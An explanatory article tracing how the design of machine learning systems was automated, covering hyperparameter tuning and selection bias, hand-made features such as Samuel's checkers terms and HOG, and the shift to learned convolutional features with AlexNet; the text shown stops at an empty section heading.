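# How the design of machine learning systems was automated, from hand-made features to AI agents that run the experiments

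## The choices that go into a machine learning system

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To make a program that tells a handwritten 3 from an 8, a programmer collects and labels images of both, then runs a learning algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a model until most of its answers match the labels. That adjustment has always been automatic, but for a long time people decided nearly everything around it, including how to turn an image into numbers, what kind of model to fit, how long to run the fitting, and when to call the result good. Since the 1950s, many of these decisions have been automated, first by the learning algorithms themselves, later by programs that search among designs, and most recently by AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it, read the result and decide what to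 do next.

### From pixels to a tested model

The steps that turn raw data into a trained and tested model are called a pipeline. The pipeline for a classifier of handwritten digits is small enough to follow from end to end. It usually uses MNIST, a set of digit images that Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges assembled in 1994.

The choices start well before any learning does. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructs how the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits was made. The US standards agency NIST had released a training set written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a much harder test set written by 500 high school students. LeCun and his colleagues wanted the training and test sets to resemble each other, so they mixed the two sources. They put half the students in the training set and the other half in the test set, so that the classifier would not be tested on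 handwriting it had already seen. They shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in a grey image of 28 by 28. A rounding error accidentally left the average digit half a pixel off centre, and Yadav and Bottou report that training on correctly centred images gives substantially worse results on the standard test set.

A feature is a number computed from raw data and given to a model as input. Here the features are the brightness values of the 784 pixels, but a designer could instead count the closed loops in each digit or measure the slant of its strokes.

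The next choice is the model. LibreTexts' *How to choose a neural network's hyper-parameters?*, a textbook chapter, uses a neural network with 784 inputs, a middle or "hidden" layer of 30 units, and ten outputs, one per digit. The layers, their sizes and how they connect make up the network's architecture. Each hidden or output unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The network's answer is the digit with the largest output. The hidden layer has 784 × 30 weights and 30 constants, and the output layer has 30 × 10 weights and 10 constants, which makes 23,860 numbers in all. These are the parameters, also loosely called weights, and training sets them. The 30 values that the hidden layer computes for an image are a learned representation, which means they are features produced by training instead of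 by hand.

Training begins from random parameters. The program computes the network's outputs for a small batch of images, and a loss function turns the gap between outputs and labels into a single number. The program then works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and moves each parameter a short step that way. It repeats this batch after batch. The chapter's example uses batches of ten images and makes thirty passes over the training images.

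Somebody had to choose the thirty passes and the batch of ten, as well as the length of the step, called the learning rate, and the strength of the regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages the network from fitting chance details of the training images. These settings, like the number of hidden units, are hyperparameters, which are fixed before training starts. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, describe parameters as an output of the learning algorithm and hyperparameters as an input to it.

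The designer also chooses a metric, the score used to compare candidate models. It can differ from the loss that training lowers. For digits, the natural metric is accuracy, the share of images the network gets right. Accuracy is a poor training target because a tiny change to one weight usually doesn't change the number of right answers, so training uses a smoother substitute. In other settings, accuracy is the wrong metric. Bischl and colleagues give the example of a hospital, where missing an illness may be far worse than admitting a healthy person by mistake.

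Finally, the designer has to divide the data. The textbook chapter uses 50,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images as the training set, from which the model learns its parameters. The other 10,000 are kept out of training and form the validation set, which is used to choose between candidates. A separate set of 10,000 images, called the test set or holdout, is used only to measure the final choice.

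### An inner loop and an outer loop

The same chapter shows what choosing by hand is like. With a learning rate of 10 and a regularisation strength of 1,000, the network correctly classifies 1,030 of the 10,000 validation images after one pass through the training data and 967 after thirty, which is no better than chance. The cause isn't clear from these figures. It could be the learning rate, too few hidden units, the batch size, the loss function, the starting weights or the way the outputs encode the digits. The chapter therefore simplifies the problem to a network with no hidden layer, 1,000 training images and 100 validation images, so that each trial takes a fraction of a second. Lowering the regularisation strength to 20, to match the smaller training set, raises the score to as high as 25 out of 100. Raising the learning rate to 100 then reduces the score to 10, while lowering the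 rate to 1 increases the score to 62.

Two loops are running here, one inside the other. The inner loop is training, which sets the parameters. The outer loop sets everything else: pick some settings, run the whole inner loop, look at the validation score, pick again. Write λ for the full list of settings, Λ for the set of lists under consideration, and θ for the parameters. The outer problem is to choose λ so as to minimise the validation loss of the model trained under λ:

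$$\lambda^{*} \in \arg\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^{*}(\lambda)\big), \qquad \theta^{*}(\lambda) \in \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta, \lambda)$$

The right-hand part is the inner loop. It produces θ*(λ), the best parameters for given settings, and the left-hand part compares the results on data that the inner loop never touched. (If the metric is one where higher is better, such as accuracy, the outer loop maximises it instead.)

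*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) explains why a program that chooses both λ and θ by minimising the training loss fails. The regularisation penalty can only add to that loss, so the program would set the penalty's strength to the smallest value allowed, whatever the data, and the penalty would no longer restrain the model. The outer loop needs fresh data because the least restrained model will always fit the training data best.

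The nesting also makes the outer problem slow to solve, because evaluating one λ takes an entire training run. Franceschi and colleagues mention a standard image network that needs more than two hours on a rented cloud machine even for a small dataset. There is usually no formula linking settings to score, so the outer loop can't calculate which direction improves the result, as training does. Some settings are whole numbers or choices between alternatives, and some exist only if others take certain values. For example, the width of a third layer means nothing in a network with two layers. The inner answer is also inexact. As *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, programs rarely solve the training problem fully, so in practice θ*(λ) is whatever training had reached when it stopped, and a different random start would have given a slightly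 different score.

Choosing what to include in λ can matter more than choosing the type of model. Franceschi and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Yogatama and co-workers used logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. Four of the model's seven settings concerned the features, such as how long a run of words to count as one unit and whether to drop very common words. Other researchers had fixed those four in advance. With all seven tuned, logistic regression reached 91.56% accuracy, against 91.58% for one neural network and 92.22% for a more elaborate one. The choice of learning algorithm can also be an entry in λ, as it is in software that assembles whole pipelines.

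### How fast the choices multiply

*pTNAS (2024)*, a method for designing networks automatically, gives a small example. If a network has six hidden layers and each can have one of five widths, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, possible architectures with nothing else varied.

The digit classifier has more than six settings to choose. Ten of them are the number of layers, their width, the learning rate, how quickly that rate falls during training, the regularisation strength, the batch size, the number of passes, the spread of the starting weights, the image resolution, and the share of training images to tilt slightly as extra practice. Five values for each gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. The textbook chapter's network took about ten seconds per pass on a laptop, so thirty passes take about five minutes. Trying every combination one after another at that speed would take about 93 years, and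 an eleventh setting with five values would raise that to 464. Faster computers shorten the search, but each such setting still multiplies its length by five, and modern networks take far longer to train than this one.

Any method that automates the outer loop therefore tries only a small fraction of the candidates. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018), a survey of automated network design, splits such methods into three parts, and the split works just as well for other settings. The search space is the set of candidates the search can try. The search strategy is the rule for picking the next candidate. The performance estimate is the measurement used to judge a candidate, often a quick approximation because fully training every candidate would take too much computation.

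The hand-tuning above had all three parts, informally. Its search space was whatever the person thought of changing. The strategy was to change one setting, look at the result, and guess again. The performance estimate was accuracy on 100 images after training on 1,000, which only roughly approximates accuracy after proper training and so can rank candidates wrongly. The search space is the easiest part to overlook because a person defines it before the search begins. Elsken and colleagues describe a trade-off in how it is defined. Prior knowledge about good designs shrinks the space and simplifies the search, but it also introduces a human bias that may keep the search from finding anything beyond what people already know.

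### Why the winner's score looks too good

A validation score is measured on a finite sample, so it depends partly on luck. For a single model chosen in advance, luck is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. But the best score among many candidates tends to be too high, because the candidate that earned it was probably lucky as well as good.

Bischl and colleagues isolate the effect with a classifier that ignores its input and guesses between two equally common classes. Its settings do nothing, so its true error is always 0.5. On 100 validation examples, a typical setting gets 50 right, give or take 5. Tuning over more settings raises the best score without improving the classifier. The best of ten settings will get about 58 right, the best of a hundred about 62 or 63, and the best of a thousand about 66.

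Suppose a hundred digit-reading networks each have a true error rate of exactly 2%. On 1,000 validation images, each makes 20 errors on average, but the best of the hundred will make only about 10, so its measured error rate is half its true one. On 10,000 images, the average is 200 errors and the best network will make about 165. These figures assume that the networks' errors are independent. Real networks misread many of the same images, which reduces the difference between the best network's measured and true error rates but doesn't eliminate it.

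An inflated score doesn't affect the choice if the ranking is still right, but luck can change the ranking too. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) showed that, for this reason, how noisy a selection score is matters at least as much as whether it is right on average. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed tuning runs from seven published collections to find out how often this does damage, which had been unclear. It checked whether each run had dropped a candidate with a better test score for one with a better validation score. Among runs where tuning had helped at all, about 60% showed no such loss. In about 10%, the loss was so severe that the final pick did worse on test data than the default or first settings tried. The rate ranged from almost nothing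 in one collection to more than half of runs in two others.

The standard protection is a test set that nobody uses until the choice is final. When data is scarce, cross-validation makes better use of it. Practitioners split the data into, say, five parts, train on four and score on the fifth, repeat this until each part has been used for scoring, and average the results. But a cross-validation score used for choosing is as inflated as any other score used that way, so a fair measurement requires a further outer split, with data kept out of the tuning entirely.

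In practice, researchers have used the same public test sets repeatedly, which gradually turns them into validation sets. Yadav and Bottou measured this effect on MNIST. Its creators had made 60,000 test images but distributed only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000, which no one had used to tune a model. One classic network had an error rate of 0.82% on the official images and 1.08% on the reconstructed ones. Other models also did worse on the reconstructed images, but their ranking hardly changed, and the best model remained the same.

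The reason is that the chance selection of test images affects both models in much the same way. Yadav and Bottou give an example in which one model makes 200 errors on 10,000 images and another makes 170, with 40 images misclassified only by the weaker model and 10 only by the stronger. The conclusion that the first model is worse holds even if this is one of up to 4,545 such comparisons. After just 50 experiments, however, the weaker model's error rate is uncertain by half a percentage point either way, which is more than the 0.3-point gap between the models. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) looked for the same kind of overfitting in more than a hundred public Kaggle competitions and found little evidence that it was substantial. Rankings therefore deserve more trust than scores, at least where the test data is plentiful and resembles the data the model will meet in use. This may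 not hold for small validation sets or for searches that try far more candidates than a person would, including those by research agents, whose overfitting researchers have begun to measure.

### Decisions that can change hands

The outer loop involves several decisions, which are never all automated at once. A program may pick the next trial while a person still writes the list of what may be tried, and that was the usual arrangement for decades. Someone also has to choose the metric, and a search will optimize a bad metric as readily as a good one. Someone decides which data to use and how to split it, including which writers' samples go on each side of the split in a handwriting dataset. And someone decides whether to accept the result, which requires care because an apparent improvement can be due to chance. *BRIDGE (2026)*, a proposed checkpoint for updates to models already in use,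 cites replication studies in which changing only the random start or the data split moved scores by as much as the reported improvement.

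## Features designed by hand, 1950s to 2011

The first learning programs automated only the setting of weights. For the next half century, people still chose how to describe the data. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program of this kind running by 1955 and showed it on television in February 1956.

### The terms in Samuel's checkers program

The program looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and picked the move with the best outcome against an opponent who would also choose well. As Samuel explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the score was a weighted sum:

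$$\text{score}(s) = P(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_i f_i(s)$$

Here P(s) is the piece advantage in position s, with a king worth 3 and an ordinary man 2. Each f is a feature, which Samuel called a term, and each w is its weight. Samuel wrote the rule for every term. One counts the squares that a side could move to. Another counts single empty squares between two pieces on a diagonal or between a piece and the edge. A third adds a point for each man in the fifth or sixth row and subtracts one for each man in the third or fourth. The program computed each term for both sides and used the difference.

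Samuel supplied 38 terms besides the piece advantage. 27 were simple, and the other 11 were yes-or-no combinations of two simple terms, such as good mobility together with weak control of the centre. There were 1,404 possible combinations, four for each pair of simple terms, so he tried only a few.

The program could choose features only from the 38 terms Samuel had designed. It used 16 at a time and kept 22 in reserve. After each move, it compared the score it had given the previous position with the score it got by looking ahead from the new one. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, and the terms that had counted in the program's favour needed more weight. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each term's contribution and the sign of the difference between the two scores, and set the weights from these correlations. After each move, the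 term with the lowest correlation received a mark. A term with eight marks moved to the back of the reserve list, and the term at the front replaced it.

Samuel reported that 8 to 10 hours of machine time were enough for such a program to play better than the person who wrote it. He controlled the program's goal by fixing the sign of P. He noted that if the sign were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better giveaway checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

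Samuel could also read what the program had learned, because it regularly printed the twelve terms with the largest weights. During the first 28 practice games, at least 20 different terms reached the top of the list, and two returned there with their signs reversed. Samuel concluded that the learning was unstable. Among other changes, he brought in new terms more slowly, and the learning was much steadier in the next series of games. After 42 games of that series, the top term was a combination of mobility and control of the centre, and the second was the kings' control of the centre, both of which a checkers player could understand and disagree with.

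Samuel had no satisfactory way to make the program invent terms. He could not define some of the concepts that experts seemed to use, and he found a few of his own terms more or less by accident. In a follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he replaced the weighted sum with tables that held a learned value for each combination of values in a small group of terms. He measured agreement with the moves recommended in checkers books on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the program rates the book's move above every alternative. After about 180,000 book moves, the weighted sum scored 0.26 and the tables scored 0.48 with the same 27 terms. Combining the terms differently helped, but people still wrote the list, and Samuel judged that a program that generated its own terms was as far off as it had been in 1959.

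### From a photograph to 3,780 numbers

Unlike a checkers position, which is a list of pieces and squares, a photograph is a grid of brightness values, nearly all of which change when a cloud passes or the subject takes a step. Before a simple classifier could work with photographs, someone had to find numbers that stay roughly constant under such changes. *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) presented such numbers for finding people in pictures. The detector moves a window 64 pixels wide and 128 high across an image at several sizes, and classifies each window as containing a person or not. The classifier receives a description of the window called the histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG.

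The computation starts with the gradient, which measures how brightness changes around a pixel. For a pixel at (x, y), with I standing for brightness:

$$g_x = I(x+1,y) - I(x-1,y), \qquad g_y = I(x,y+1) - I(x,y-1)$$

$$m = \sqrt{g_x^2 + g_y^2}, \qquad \theta = \arctan(g_y / g_x)$$

Suppose a pixel's left and right neighbours have brightness 50 and 110, and those above and below have 80 and 100. Then the horizontal difference is 60, the vertical difference is 20, the magnitude m is about 63 and the direction θ is about 18 degrees. Outlines produce large gradients, while brightening every pixel by the same amount does not change the gradients. Using gradients as features reflects a judgement that outlines identify people better than absolute brightness does.

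Next, the program divides the window into a grid of cells, 8 across and 16 down, each 8 by 8 pixels. It sorts the 64 gradients in each cell by direction into nine bins of 20 degrees and adds each gradient's magnitude to its bin. McCormick (2013) illustrates this step on a photograph. The example pixel adds 63 to the bin for 0 to 20 degrees, though the full method splits each contribution between neighbouring bins. The nine totals record how strongly brightness changes in each direction, but not where in the cell it changes. This reflects the judgement that small differences, such as a shoulder two or three pixels higher or a slope that differs by a few degrees, don't matter.

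The bins cover 180 degrees instead of 360, so a change from dark to light counts the same as a change from light to dark. This suits the detection of people, because a coat can outline a person whether it is darker or lighter than the background.

Shadows remain a problem, because halving the brightness of part of an image halves the gradients there. The program therefore groups the cells into blocks of two by two, strings together the block's four histograms into a list v of 36 numbers, and divides the list by its own length:

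$$v \leftarrow \frac{v}{\sqrt{\lVert v \rVert^2 + \varepsilon^2}}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero in blank areas. If a shadow halves every gradient in the block, it also halves the length of v, and the result hardly changes. By normalising within small blocks instead of over the whole window, the designers assumed that lighting varies across a scene.

The blocks overlap. Each one starts a single cell further along than the last, which gives 7 positions across the window and 15 down. *Histogram of Oriented Gradients (HOG)*, a set of University of Maryland lecture slides, gives the total:

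$$15 \times 7 \times 4 \times 9 = 3{,}780$$

The 128 cells would yield only 1,152 numbers if each appeared only once. The rest arise because most cells appear in four blocks, scaled against different neighbours in each.

A linear classifier then learns one weight for each of the 3,780 numbers, plus a constant. Every earlier step is fixed. Dalal and Triggs chose those steps by hand, varying each stage of the computation and measuring the effect on detection. They found that fine-scale gradients, fine direction bins, fairly coarse cells and strong normalisation in overlapping blocks all helped. Their features separated people from background almost perfectly on the existing MIT pedestrian dataset, so they assembled a harder one with more than 1,800 annotated images of people.

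### Words, visual words and sound

Features for text took less ingenuity to design. *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* (Domingos, 2012) describes a spam filter whose input has one entry for each word in the dictionary, set to 1 if the word appears in the email and 0 if it doesn't. Other systems count how often each word occurs. Both methods discard word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" produce identical inputs. Designers accepted this loss when sorting emails or news stories by topic.

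Computer vision researchers borrowed the idea. They first needed an equivalent of words for images, and many used SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which David Lowe published in 1999. SIFT finds distinctive spots in an image and describes the patch around each with a 4 by 4 grid of direction histograms, much like HOG's. Each histogram has eight bins, so the description has 128 numbers. SIFT measures the patch relative to the spot's size and main direction, so the description stays similar when the object appears larger or rotated.

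Two patches rarely have exactly the same 128 numbers, so researchers grouped similar ones. They collected patches from many images and ran k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each patch to the nearest of k centres and moving each centre to the average of its patches. The final centres are the "visual words". To describe a new image, a program assigns each patch to its nearest visual word and counts how often each word appears. A face with its eyes and mouth rearranged would get much the same counts as a normal one, so many systems also divided the image into regions and counted within each. The visual words, a small part of the description, came from data, but people still chose how to describe each patch, how many words to use and how to divide the image.

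In speech recognition, the standard features imitated human hearing. A program cut the recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, measured the energy at each frequency, and summed it within a few dozen bands. The bands were narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones because the ear separates low pitches more finely. The program then took the logarithm of each sum, since perceived loudness grows much more slowly than energy. A final transformation reduced each frame to about 13 numbers, which describe the broad shape of the spectrum and largely discard the pitch of the voice. That suits English, where pitch rarely distinguishes one word from another, but in Mandarin it often does, so designers of Mandarin systems added pitch back as a separate feature.

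### The ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011

The ImageNet contest tested hand-made image features on a much larger scale than before. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and had to classify new ones. Each photograph had one official label but might show several things, so a program could give five answers and was right if any matched. The top-5 error is the share of images for which all five answers were wrong. A trained human's top-5 error is about 5%, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

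Eleven teams entered in 2010. According to the organisers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), their errors ran from 28.2% to 78.7%. The winners came from NEC Laboratories America and two universities, and Lin, Lv and colleagues (2011), in *Large-scale Image Classification*, describe their system. It shrank each image to at most 500 pixels a side and covered it with patches of three sizes. It described the patches with HOG, for shape, and with local binary patterns, which record whether each pixel is darker or lighter than its neighbours and so capture texture. (The organisers list SIFT in place of HOG, but the slides that NEC-UIUC (2010) presented at the contest also list HOG.)

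The system then compared the patches with a codebook of visual words, using two methods that kept more detail than plain counting. One expressed each patch as a mixture of its nearest words, typically 20 of them. The other recorded how the patch differed from its single nearest word. After pooling the results by region, the system had between 81,920 and 262,144 numbers for each image, depending on the settings. The team produced six of these descriptions for every image. Processing took 2 to 15 seconds per image, so describing the whole training set once would have taken 27 to 208 days. Twenty machines running in parallel reduced that to between six hours and two days.

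The system used labels only in its last step, so training on them could not adjust anything earlier. In that step, the team trained 1,000 linear support vector machines for each description, one per category. A support vector machine is a classifier trained to leave a wide margin between the examples on either side of its boundary. With 262,144 inputs and 1,000 categories, each description had about 262 million learned weights.

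The 2010 runner-up, a team from Xerox's European research centre, won in 2011 with an error of 25.8%, against 31.0% for the next team. Its features also used a codebook, recording how an image's patches deviated from it on average. The team compressed these long descriptions and again classified them with linear support vector machines. The winning error was 2.4 percentage points lower than in 2010, though the set of images was somewhat different. In 2012, the best system with hand-made features had an error of 26.2%, while the winner, AlexNet, a neural network that learned its features from pixels, reached 16.4%.

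### Where the work went

As this period was ending, Domingos, a machine learning researcher at the University of Washington, wrote an article to record the field's folk knowledge. He wrote that features were easily the most important factor in whether a project succeeded, and practitioners of the time would probably have agreed. Designing features usually took most of the effort, and newcomers were often surprised by how little of a project consisted of running a learning algorithm. The algorithms were largely general-purpose, but each new field needed its own features. Domingos considered people's time scarcer than data or computing power.

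Domingos based his account on experience rather than an experiment, but the contest results fit it reasonably well. The top two teams of 2010 both used linear support vector machines but described images differently, and their errors differed by 5.4 points, though they also trained their classifiers differently. Samuel's tables improved his program's judgement without any new features, which is evidence that the learner could matter a lot too.

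Domingos considered automating the design of features one of the field's holy grails. A common method was to generate many candidates and keep those that individually gave the most information about the answer. This method misses features that are useful only in combination. If two switches control a staircase light, for example, the light may be on exactly when the switches are in different positions. The position of one switch alone doesn't help predict whether the light is on, so the method would discard both. Testing combinations avoids this, but their number grows quickly. Samuel's 27 simple terms yield 1,404 combinations of two and 23,400 of three, and with so many candidates, some will fit the training data by chance. Software for tabular data later made progress on the problem.

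### Readable inputs and unwritten knowledge

Hand-made features let people understand a model's inputs. If a pedestrian detector gives a large positive weight to near-vertical edges in the part of the image where a shoulder would be, an engineer can see that it relies on those edges. If a spam filter blocks a legitimate email, the filter's owner can look up which words raised the score. Designers could also leave out information on purpose, as speech engineers did with pitch, and know that the classifier would never receive it.

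The features became harder to interpret as the systems grew. Someone at NEC could explain how the program computed any of the 262,144 numbers for a photograph, but it was harder to say what each number meant, because k-means had produced the visual words behind them and most of those words had no name.

Hand-made features also carried over poorly from one field to another. Samuel accepted from the start that his approach meant reprogramming for each new application. HOG transferred better than most. It was designed for pedestrians and also helped to classify a thousand kinds of object, but it was no use for speech or text.

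The main limit on designing features by hand was how much experts could put into words. Samuel consulted some of the best checkers players in the world and found that they couldn't express most of what they knew, least of all in a form he could program. The stronger the player, the more intuitive and even confused the reasoning seemed to him. In vision the difficulty was more general, because nobody can write down how they recognise a dog, even though almost everyone can do it. Designers could define edges and textures, so they used those as features and trained a classifier to recognise dogs from a weighted sum of them.

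## Features learned from data, 1989 to 2019

A convolutional network learns its image features from labelled examples, so nobody has to describe what a dog looks like. HOG also uses the network's basic operation when it computes a horizontal gradient by multiplying three neighbouring pixels by −1, 0 and 1 and adding the results. Those three numbers form a filter, a small grid of weights that a program applies at every position in an image. Dalal and Triggs fixed the numbers in advance, whereas a convolutional network treats them as parameters and learns them from the examples.

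### How a network learns its filters

For a grey image x, a filter with a 5 by 5 grid of weights w and a constant b computes

$$z(i,j) = b + \sum_{u=0}^{4}\sum_{v=0}^{4} w(u,v)\,x(i+u,\,j+v), \qquad y(i,j) = \max(0,\,z(i,j))$$

at each position (i, j). The resulting grid of outputs y is a feature map, with high values where the image resembles the pattern in the filter. Replacing negative values with zero matters because without some such step, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than a single weighted sum.

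On the 28 by 28 digit images, a 5 by 5 filter fits in 24 positions across and 24 down, giving 576 outputs. A layer with six such filters has 3,456 outputs but only 6 × (25 + 1) = 156 parameters, because each filter uses the same 25 weights and one bias at every position. If every output had its own bias and its own weight for each of the 784 pixels, as in the textbook network described earlier, the layer would need 2,712,960 parameters. The reduction depends on the assumptions that useful patterns in images are small and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting in another.

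A filter in the second layer takes all six feature maps as input, so it has 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 weights and can respond to combinations of features, such as two edges that meet in a corner. Between layers, many networks use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of a map. Pooling shrinks the maps, so later filters cover more of the original image.

Training has to find out how each weight affects the loss, and it works backwards from the last layer. Let δ(i, j) be the amount by which the loss changes, per unit, when z(i, j) rises slightly. The effect of one filter weight is then

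$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w(u,v)} = \sum_{i,j} \delta(i,j)\,x(i+u,\,j+v)$$

If δ is 0.2 at some position and the pixel under the weight is 0.5, that position contributes 0.1, which favors lowering the weight. The sum adds the contributions from all 576 positions. To get the δ values for the layer below, the program passes each δ back through the same weights that carried the signal forward, adds up what arrives at each unit, and puts zero wherever the unit's output was zero. This procedure is called backpropagation. People guide it only through the label at the end, without specifying what any filter should detect.

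### LeCun's digit readers and the long wait

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network by backpropagation to read handwritten zip codes. In *Helping robots see the big picture*, LeCun traces the idea to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found in experiments on cats that the brain builds images in stages, starting with simple elements such as edges. A later version, LeNet, had five layers with parameters. The first of these had 6 filters and the second had 16, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*.

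The approach worked on digits, yet for two decades most vision researchers kept designing features by hand, which worked better on the datasets they had. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a large convolutional network from scratch on Caltech-101, a standard collection of about a hundred object categories, using 30 training images per category. It reached 46.5% accuracy, while a 2009 system with hand-made features had reached 84.3%. With so few examples, a large network fits the chance details of its training images. Large networks were also too slow to train on detailed photographs until researchers wrote fast convolution programs for graphics processors (GPUs).

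Networks with many layers were also hard to train. At the time, units passed their sums through a curve that flattens at both ends, and one common curve has a slope of at most 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the curve's slope at each layer, so ten layers can shrink the signal to about a millionth, apart from the effect of the weights. In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed training a network one layer at a time. Each layer first learned regularities in its input without labels, and its outputs became the input to the next. Training with labels then adjusted all the layers from this better starting point. The method revived interest in deep networks, but Donahue, Jia and colleagues noted in *DeCAF* (2013) that its successes with convolutional networks had mostly been on small datasets.

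### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton designed AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest without layer-by-layer pretraining. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes its five convolutional layers, which have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. The first layer's filters are 11 by 11 pixels and move four pixels at a time. The second layer's filters are 5 by 5, and those in the other three layers are 3 by 3. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each follow, then 1,000 outputs, one per category. The network has about 60 million parameters. Only about 2.3 million are in the convolutional layers, while nearly 38 million connect the last feature maps to the first fully connected layer.

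The designers replaced the flattening curve with max(0, z), which let a small test network reach a given training error six times faster. They split the network across two GPUs with 3 gigabytes of memory each and trained it for about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images, which took five to six days. To limit overfitting, they trained on random crops, mirror images and slightly recoloured versions of the photographs. They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with probability one half at every training step, so that no unit can rely on any particular other unit.

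Their winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against the runner-up's 26.2%. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger ImageNet collection of 15 million images. The 16.4% mentioned earlier comes from averaging five networks trained only on the contest's images. One of these networks alone had an error of 18.2%, still 8 points below the runner-up's.

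Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part to measure its contribution.

| Part of the design | Reduction in top-1 error (points) | Reduction in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full network on two GPUs, against about half the filters on one | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Scaling each output by those of neighbouring filters | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Pooling regions that overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |
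| Random colour changes in training | over 1 | not reported |
| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | not reported |

No single part comes close to explaining the lead over hand-made features. Zeiler and Fergus removed several layers from a copy of the network. Without two of the middle convolutional layers, the top-1 error rose from 40.5% to 45.4%, and without the two large fully connected layers it rose to 44.8%. Without all four it rose to 71.3%, a far larger increase than the other two combined, which suggests that depth mattered more than any particular layer. A part's effect also depends on the rest of the network. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, tried scaling each filter's output by those of neighbouring filters in their own network and found no benefit.

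The designers of AlexNet no longer chose features, but they still chose the number of layers, the number and size of the filters, how far each filter moves, which layers exchange data between the GPUs, the spread of the starting weights, the batch size of 128, the dropout rate and the regularisation strength. They used a validation set to find four constants for the scaling step. They lowered the learning rate by hand three times, dividing it by ten whenever the validation error stopped improving. They also relied on knowledge about the world when they altered the training images. Mirroring works for pictures of dogs, but someone building a digit reader would have to leave it out because a mirrored 3 is no longer a 3.

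### Speech and language

Speech recognition changed in a similar way at about the same time. In 2012, Hinton and researchers from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM described systems in which a deep network replaced an older statistical model used to identify the speech sound in each short frame of a recording. The networks often did better when they received the energy in each frequency band directly, so designers could drop the final hand-made transformation but kept the frequency bands. A separate model still assembled the sounds into words.

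In 2011, Ronan Collobert and colleagues published a network that used nearly the same design for several language tasks, including marking parts of speech and finding names. Earlier systems used different hand-made features for each task. Collobert's network learned a list of numbers for every word, largely from unlabelled text, and used those lists as its input. A few hand-made additions, such as word endings and lists of place names, still improved its results.

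### Using ImageNet features for other tasks

AlexNet needed more than a million labelled images, which few projects had. Researchers therefore tried keeping the layers trained on ImageNet fixed and training only a linear classifier on their outputs. Earlier systems had used the same kind of classifier on hand-made features, so learned and hand-made features could be compared fairly directly.

On Caltech-101, Donahue and colleagues reached 86.9% accuracy with the outputs of one AlexNet layer, against 84.3% for the system that combined five hand-made features. Zeiler and Fergus got a larger gain on the harder Caltech-256, 74.2% against 55.2%, and needed only six training images per category to beat the older method's result with sixty. They also found that later layers of the network gave better features, as a linear classifier on Caltech-101 scored 44.8% with the first layer's outputs, 72.3%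 with the third's and 86.2% with the fifth's.

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, used a similar network, OverFeat, to convert each image into 4,096 numbers, and tested these features on tasks less similar to ImageNet. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Best earlier system without a neural network | Learned features | Learned features with augmentation |
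|---|---|---|---|
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| 200 bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |

In their plain form, the learned features lost all three comparisons. They won after Razavian and colleagues added cropped and rotated copies of the training images and rescaled the feature values. The older systems also used extra information. The one for birds used marked body parts, and the one for flowers used outlines separating each flower from its background. Hand-made features also won on PASCAL 2012, whose photographs show whole scenes with several objects. Zeiler and Fergus scored 79.0% there, against 82.2% for the best earlier system.

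The learned features had an advantage in data because most of the older systems had never used ImageNet's labels, so some of the credit belongs to the people who labelled ImageNet. The same architecture scored 46.5% on Caltech-101 when it started from random weights and 86.5% with its ImageNet features. Where the advantage came from hardly mattered to someone with a small dataset, because the features were free to download and took no further design work.

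### Looking at learned features

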